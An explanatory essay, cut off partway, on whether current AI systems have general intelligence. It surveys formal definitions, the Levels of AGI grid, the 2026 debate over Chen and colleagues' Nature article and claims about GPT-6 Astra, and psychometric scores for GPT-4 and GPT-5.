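# Whether current AI has only modest general intelligence, and how long that may last

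## What do "general intelligence", "human-level" and "superintelligence" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to perform well across many different kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, usually means a computer system about as capable as one person across most mental tasks. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The AI systems of December 2026 write working software and help to formalise hard mathematical proofs, yet they fail at some things most adults find easy. Some researchers conclude that these systems have only modest general intelligence, while others hold that AGI has arrived. Forecasters also disagree widely about the length of the period of moderate capability, when AI systems are broadly useful but not superintelligent. Both disagreements are partly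 about wording, because "human-level" can mean the level of very different people.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values (its weights). Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, code and images. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming, a grader scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After that, the developers fix the weights, and the model normally learns nothing lasting from later use. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November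 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Information about events after June has to come from text the user supplies or from a tool.

Current models also reason at length, producing many intermediate steps before the answer. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, describes such reasoning models as central to the capability gains of the last two years. Tools further extend what a model can do. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe them as functions that an AI agent can call to pull information from an outside source or push information to it. Common examples are a search engine and a program that runs code. The software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, so a test score always reflects the model and the harness together.

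The three big US developers all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. No developer has a clear lead. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's benchmark index at its maximum setting, and that the leading models tied at 62 points when Fable ran one setting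 lower.

### Narrow and general ability

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Researchers still call its ability narrow, because it does nothing else. A general system handles many kinds of task and copes when the task changes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the difference with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

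A single frontier model can translate a letter, debug a program and discuss a medical paper, so it is not narrow in the way AlphaFold is. It is harder to say how general such models are, because the answer depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each one gets.

### Intelligence as a matter of degree

Legg and Hutter proposed the most ambitious answer to that problem. They took experts' informal definitions of intelligence, reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this mathematically. In their framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment returns observations and a numerical reward. Almost any game, test or job can be described this way. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward of one dollar if it is right. If the coins were biased, an intelligent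 agent would notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The measure adds up the agent's performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the reward from an environment with a 10-bit description is multiplied by 1/1,024, and the reward from one with a 20-bit description by about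 a millionth.

The weights must be unequal, because giving infinitely many environments the same weight would not produce a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justified their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. For example, when asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

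This is also the part of the measure that critics attack. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. The objection matters because a different weighting could rank the same agents in a different order. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues more generally that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks, and that a very small change in that distribution can be enough for a system to stop counting as AGI. Legg and Hutter can reply that simplicity is at least a less parochial standard than puzzles chosen by people from one culture. That is a reason to prefer their weighting to an arbitrary one, but it does not show that the tasks people care about are the simple ones.

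The formula gives every agent a single score, and no point on the scale marks where intelligence begins. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores low, because it earns high reward only in chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A very basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that earned reward after each observation, scores higher than Deep Blue, and a learner that remembers two steps instead of one generally scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score by definition. On this scale, general intelligence is a matter of degree. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) rely on this continuum in *From AGI to ASI* when they decline to set exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence.

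The measure cannot settle practical disputes, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable and testers can only approximate the score on a finite sample of environments. It also doesn't show where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter thought it possible that humans would not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the architecture and training method of today's models, not with a trained model whose weights are fixed.

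### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a more practical scheme. It classifies systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard. The examples below come from the paper, and the general systems among them date from 2023.

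| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
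| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues assign a general system to a level only if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The requirement covers learning new skills and asking for help when needed, but not physical tasks. They rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

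Morris and colleagues rated language models "Emerging" as of September 2023, which is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Their grid has held up better than that rating, but it is incomplete. They supply no set of tasks and no pass mark, though they expect the mark to be a very high percentage. The grid also has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) tries to fill the gap between them with graded levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate across the majority of human cognitive domains.

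### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This has the advantage of referring to something measurable. But Morris and colleagues point out that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They add that a system produces economic value only when somebody deploys it, so a capable system could fail the test for legal or social reasons. A definition can also depend on money instead of ability. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that would bring in 100 billion dollars.

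In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing by welcoming journalists to "the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). Standards for AGI vary so much that two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's threshold to their "Exceptional" level, most older definitions of AGI to "Competent", and the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI to "Emerging".

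### Which human?

How a system ranks against humans depends on which humans it is compared with. For example, a system that translates clumsily from Japanese would outperform the median adult, who knows no Japanese, but fall short of the median translator and further short of the best one.

Published definitions measure AI against different levels of human ability. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Another definition, based on ten human mental abilities, takes a well-educated adult as the standard. Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and acknowledges that no single human has this type of intelligence, though a large collection of experts would. Some definitions of superintelligence set a higher standard still, comparing AI with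 whole organisations.

The middle of the range has a similar problem. The percentiles in the Levels grid refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. No single adult has most skills, so a "Competent" system that matched an ordinary accountant at accounting, an ordinary programmer at programming and an ordinary translator at Japanese would already be more versatile than any living person. This is a harder standard than the median human used by Genewein and colleagues, although they treat the two as equivalent.

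Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. He argues that humans differ too much in education and access to tools, and that they are not general in any formal sense because they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. His argument succeeds against a bare claim that a system "is human-level", but it is much weaker against a claim that specifies the person, the tasks and the resources allowed. His own formal definition of AGI requires nearly the same details.

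### Two readings of "modest" and two ends of the period

Saying that current AI has modest general intelligence can mean that its overall ability is below that of an ordinary educated adult. It can also mean that AI is near human level, perhaps somewhat above it, but far below superintelligence. If a model matched educated adults across most mental tasks, including new ones, that would refute the first claim but not the second.

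The below-adult reading also depends on how one combines scores across a jagged profile, meaning abilities far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. If a system were at the 99th percentile of adults on 60 per cent of tasks and at the 10th percentile on the rest, its average would be about the 63rd percentile, above the typical adult. Under the Levels grid, with a very high pass mark, the same system would not count as "Competent". Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the disagreement over current systems is of this kind.

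Saying that current AI is far from superintelligence requires some idea of where superintelligence starts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a well-known definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This leaves open whether "humans" means individuals or groups. Morris and colleagues compare AI with individuals, so they consider a system superintelligent if it outperforms every person across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring a system to exceed large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Shane Legg is an author of both papers, so the difference reflects a choice about what to compare rather than a divide between rival schools.

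The period of moderate capability could therefore end when AI is better than the best individuals at nearly everything, or when it is better than large expert organisations. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second, since a firm or a research field achieves things that its most gifted member could not achieve alone. The interval between the two might be short, because developers can copy a digital system with everything it has learned and run many instances at once. It might also be long, if many copies work together badly. A forecast of "ten years to superintelligence" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which standard it refers to.

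## Do current AI systems have general intelligence at all?

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a short opinion article by four researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They argued that large language models, the kind of network behind today's frontier models, already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Philosophers, computer scientists and long-standing critics of AI replied within weeks, and their exchange contains most of the arguments on both sides.

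### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then describe general intelligence in terms of breadth and depth. A system has breadth if it is capable in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth if it performs strongly in them.

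Their argument begins with the premise that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, though clear cases exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article at length. They think humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

Johnson, in an account for the University of California, summarises their list of what general intelligence does not require. A system need not be perfect, because even experts have gaps in their own fields. It need not master everything, because no person can. It need not work as a human mind does, because the brain is only one possible design. It also need not be superintelligent, and Chen complains that the public debate often confuses superintelligence with general intelligence.

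Chen and colleagues' next premise is that machines should be held to the same standard of evidence as people. We judge whether other people understand something by their conversation, their behaviour and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.

Finally, they argue that current models meet this standard. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues claim only that current models reach the two lower tiers, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence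 on much weaker evidence.

The lowest tier is based on a version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in typed conversation. Researchers at the University of California San Diego reported the results in 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how people talked for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

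The model was therefore very good at seeming human in a short chat, but this is weak evidence of general intelligence. Five minutes leaves little time for hard questions, and much simpler programs have fooled people too. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. The argument therefore has to depend mostly on the expert tier.

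### Objections to the definition

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) attacks the argument's starting definition of intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks. He says the definition is circular if a cognitive task is simply one that requires intelligence. He also finds it too broad, since a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. He compares the argument's proponents to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. The miner may be right, but pyrite would also have met his definition. In Feser's view, the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

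Feser thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language follows from this capacity but is not the same thing. He argues that computers can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and have no access to their meaning. He compares this to stage magic. However good the trick, we know it is not real magic, because sleight of hand could never produce real magic.

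Chen and colleagues can answer that they rely on clear cases more than on a definition. People could tell a thinking person from a calculator long before anyone had a theory of intelligence. This is only a partial answer, because language models are not a clear case, and a theory would be most useful for unclear cases. But Feser's position also has a weakness. If a machine's performance can never count as evidence of intelligence, his view gives us no way to predict what machines will be able to do. A reader of his blog asked whether there was any specific behaviour that computers would never manage, and he names none in the essay.

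### Bodies, goals and learning

Other critics point to things that people have and language models lack. Chen and colleagues usually reply that the missing feature is a human peculiarity. They answer the objection that models lack bodies by writing that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They concede that language models do not form goals of their own or act unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

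Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in this argument. The starting definition refers to tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. Anyone who keeps that human-centred definition cannot dismiss the objection about bodies as human-centred. Restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do in their Levels of AGI grid, largely removes this problem.

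The objection about goals is harder to avoid. Will Conner, in the same discussion, suggests that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. An oracle that answers every question correctly might still be unable to do this. Chen and colleagues say autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. Conner is right that they assert this more than they argue for it.

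Learning raises a similar difficulty. Children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This argument works for chess, where the rules stay the same and the skill has already been acquired, but it is weaker for general intelligence, which includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, because the speed of learning then affects how well a system does. Some critics, however, set a standard that no human meets. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AGI researcher Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better than we do.

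### What behaviour can show

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence, at least as Chen and colleagues make it. He asks readers at Daily Nous to imagine a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed input. The table would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. A common response is that the table would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, since the example only has to show that correct output and intelligence differ.

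Maudlin is right that behaviour cannot define intelligence. But Chen and colleagues mainly use it as evidence, and a table that nobody could build does not explain how any real model produces its answers. His more damaging point is that we should take everything we know into account. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should be more careful after learning that many people make imitation fruit. Similarly, developers train language models on human writing, so fluent writing from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than fluent writing from a person.

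In *Intelligenza umana e LLM* and a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci makes the related argument that human minds and language models are not directly comparable. He reasons that our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, which science does not yet fully understand, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting text. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen, one of the four authors criticized, reasonably answers that developers know how they trained the models but not in detail how the abilities emerged. Someone can know that a network predicts the next fragment of text without knowing what it computes to predict well.

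Researchers can study those computations directly. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers and computer scientists, one contributor cites work that identifies circuits inside language models, evidence that models pick up new patterns from the text they are given, and mixed findings on whether models build systematic representations of the world. This research is more relevant to Maudlin's objection than further conversation tests would be, because it concerns how the models produce their answers.

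Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the humans frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material contained explicit signs of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can hide very different processes. The experiment supports this conclusion, but the difference was visible in behaviour across a wider range of cases, so the experiment is a better argument for more varied tests than for ignoring behaviour.

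The news study also weakens one of Chen and colleagues' replies. They excuse the models' false statements, often called hallucinations, by pointing out that humans have false memories and cognitive biases. A commenter at Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can usually say where his own knowledge is thin, and that others could check what he says against his mistakes. The study suggests that the models it tested were worse than people at saying where their knowledge was thin.

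### Test scores and generality

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly object that success on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions, does not amount to generality. Each benchmark isolates a narrow skill and leaves out most of the context in which people use it. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to train models on the test questions or on close imitations. In one medical study they cite, models kept giving correct answers when important inputs were missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the test. This suggests the models had learned something about the test that did not carry over to medicine.

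Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Such an estimate depends heavily on how firms use AI, and even a capable system would have little effect if firms adopted it slowly. The studies they use of how many workplace tasks AI can do date from 2023 and describe much weaker models.

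They also argue that language models are sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligent output, and that people mistake this for intelligence. Several contributors to Leiter Reports defend a version of this claim that is easier to assess. They say that models can interpolate, filling in the space between examples they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond those examples. One contributor says a model could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because it has examples of both, but could not have produced *Eleanor Rigby* or an original mathematical proof.

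One contributor to the same discussion replies that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation means little for such networks. Their inputs vary in so many ways at once that virtually every new input lies outside the range of the training examples, so nearly everything a model does with new material counts as extrapolation. Another contributor accepts that models only interpolate but thinks humans mostly do the same, even in science.

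Later events have also cast doubt on the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models cannot produce original proofs. When they wrote, models had solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the researchers could plausibly say that these solutions recombined known techniques, though human mathematicians also do much of their work by recombining known techniques in new ways. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model had generated it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. If the proof is correct, the claim will be hard to maintain.

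Models still clearly failed at some tasks that people find easy. The economist Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum with a given number of labelled body parts. According to a contributor to Leiter Reports, they drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. A specialist in computer vision replied that this was probably an engineering problem, and expected models to pass within one to three years. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, said that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, which leave out the unwritten reasons that often decide an appeal. Better image processing would not supply those reasons.

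### Is the question well posed?

The blog post *Turing cycles* criticises the argument of Chen and colleagues but objects more strongly to their question. It argues that human-level intelligence is a set of related abilities rather than a single quantity, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The post also objects to the term "AGI" because it suggests film robots and superintelligence even when an author explicitly excludes them. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of the word "game". If some aliens' favourite pastime was staring at a rock, we could argue endlessly about whether it was a game, because we have never needed a definition that covers such a case.

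This objection is a strong reason not to answer with a single yes or no. But we can still ask which abilities a model has and whether they hold up when the task changes. Several writers with very different views of AI's future have settled on answers of this kind.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that language models are general because training on the public web gave them knowledge of a huge range of subjects, and one model can do many jobs that used to need separate programs. But further progress has been piecemeal. To improve a model in a particular area of medicine or finance, researchers often have to find or produce large amounts of relevant data and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. A typical person has seen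 vastly less text and practised far less, yet can generalise to a wider range of tasks.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) is from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. It also says the answer depends on what "general intelligence" means. The term could refer to the combination of abilities that let humans build a civilisation, or to the stage at which people seriously argue about whether humans or AIs are smarter. AI had reached the second by then. In mid-2025 the book's authors guessed, from their impression of GPT-5, that it was still less general at reasoning than a human child because it relied on a much larger number of shallower patterns. That model is now more than a year old.

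Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from the level of ability. He tells Musser that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that AI had achieved generality. His claim that the models have some generality is compatible with nearly everything Ng says, since Ng is describing how far that generality extends.

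### The claims of September 2026

The argument became much more public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era and said that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he considered Astra's ability to operate a computer especially important, for example to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim.

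The AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang within hours, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Brockman did mention Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, but the organisation behind the benchmark said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

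The sceptics were not always more precise. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. People can at least check that prediction, though one such failure would show only that Astra's abilities are uneven, not that it lacks general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the idea of AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak criticism, because Astra is supposed to be at human level.

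### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, tried to supply the missing standard. It collected the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over several decades and looked for published results for Astra. It found no generally accepted test, but a large number of candidates:

- The imitation game, which is Turing's conversation test.
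- The Lovelace Test, which asks a system to originate something that its designers cannot account for through its design.
- The coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes as entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee.
- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts across many automatically generated environments, much as Legg and Hutter's formula would require.
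- Benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

The evidence was strong in some areas. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, and nobody had directly evaluated it on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Even for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models.

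The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof may be very informative about AI in general, but it does not show that Astra could have found it. Similar caution applies to the argument by Chen and colleagues, which is about current language models as a group.

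The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under the terms they give in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide. One task is to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and another is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

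When Astra appeared, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. He was asking for someone to try, so the post is not a record of ten failures. The formalised Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about proofs, but one success with the developer's help falls far short of handling arbitrary proofs. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, on the site Metaculus, 54 forecasters at one point together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

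Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had earlier joined Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, in defining AGI through ten equally weighted mental abilities. But he answered Huang with the tasks from the bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. The accusation has some merit. Marcus and Brundage say they took their criteria from two essays, which covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans. A system that matched leading humans in eight fields would be more versatile than any one person, though it would still fall short of superintelligence.

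In *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, Ng proposes a way to make such tests harder to game. A judge would design any task they like, without revealing it in advance to the AI or to the human taking the same test. Developers could not train for a particular set of questions, and the judge could look for the kind of simple failure that Walsh expects.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

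Some of these disagreements are about words, such as whether a generally intelligent system must have a body or form its own goals, and how high to set the threshold. A clear definition settles them. Feser's objection is about the nature of understanding, so a definition won't settle it. More testing won't settle it either, because he would not accept any performance as evidence.

The critics' strongest points are about matters of fact, such as whether a model's abilities carry over when the task changes, how much practice it needs to learn something new, whether its confidence matches its evidence, and whether it can do the ten tasks in the bet. Newer models can prove these points wrong.

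If general intelligence means performing well across many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones, then frontier models have it to some degree. A system without any could not use a computer, hold a conversation, solve hard maths problems and work out puzzles it had never seen. Chen and colleagues begin with a stronger definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and the evidence does not show that current models meet it. They then move to a description based on breadth and depth, which is easier to satisfy, without showing that the two are equivalent. Establishing the stronger claim would require testing models on a representative range of human mental abilities and reporting the weak results along with the strong ones.

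## How much general intelligence do tests of mental ability find?

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tested two OpenAI models against their ten-ability definition of AGI, on a scale where 100% represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, but later attempts to measure general intelligence still build on the framework or respond to it.

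### Ten abilities from human psychology

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, both tests may draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. Nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

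Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tasks from human tests and gave each broad ability 10% of the total. The table shows points out of ten.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra, geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
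| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
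| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | read, write and calculate quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most of the improvement came in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Some of the unchanged scores combine strong and weak results. In memory retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. In speed, both got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, and nothing for the seven other tasks, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

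An advantage of this approach is that psychologists settled the list of abilities long before anyone argued about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore cannot pass by doing well on a favourable selection of abilities. The same paper notes that the score measures coverage of many abilities but does not require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. That is a serious omission if general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, although the reasoning tasks partly test this.

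Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Today's flagship models would probably score more than 57%, given how much GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, but it is unclear how much more, or whether any of the gain would be in memory.

### Why memory storage scored zero

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. The test questions ask for things like the main conflict in a film the user showed the model last weekend, or a balance sheet in the format they discussed earlier in the week. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had any appreciable ability of this kind, because their weights are fixed and store nothing from earlier conversations. Retrieving what a model learned during training is a separate ability in the framework.

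Users can partly work around the problem by giving the model a very long text, such as all the code of a large program. The model can then use that information until the conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to using working memory in place of long-term memory. They say it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

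### Combining ten scores into one

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability makes up for a gap in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead, since a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, a comparison that fits badly with using an arithmetic mean.

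Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter rule. He starts from the family of power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

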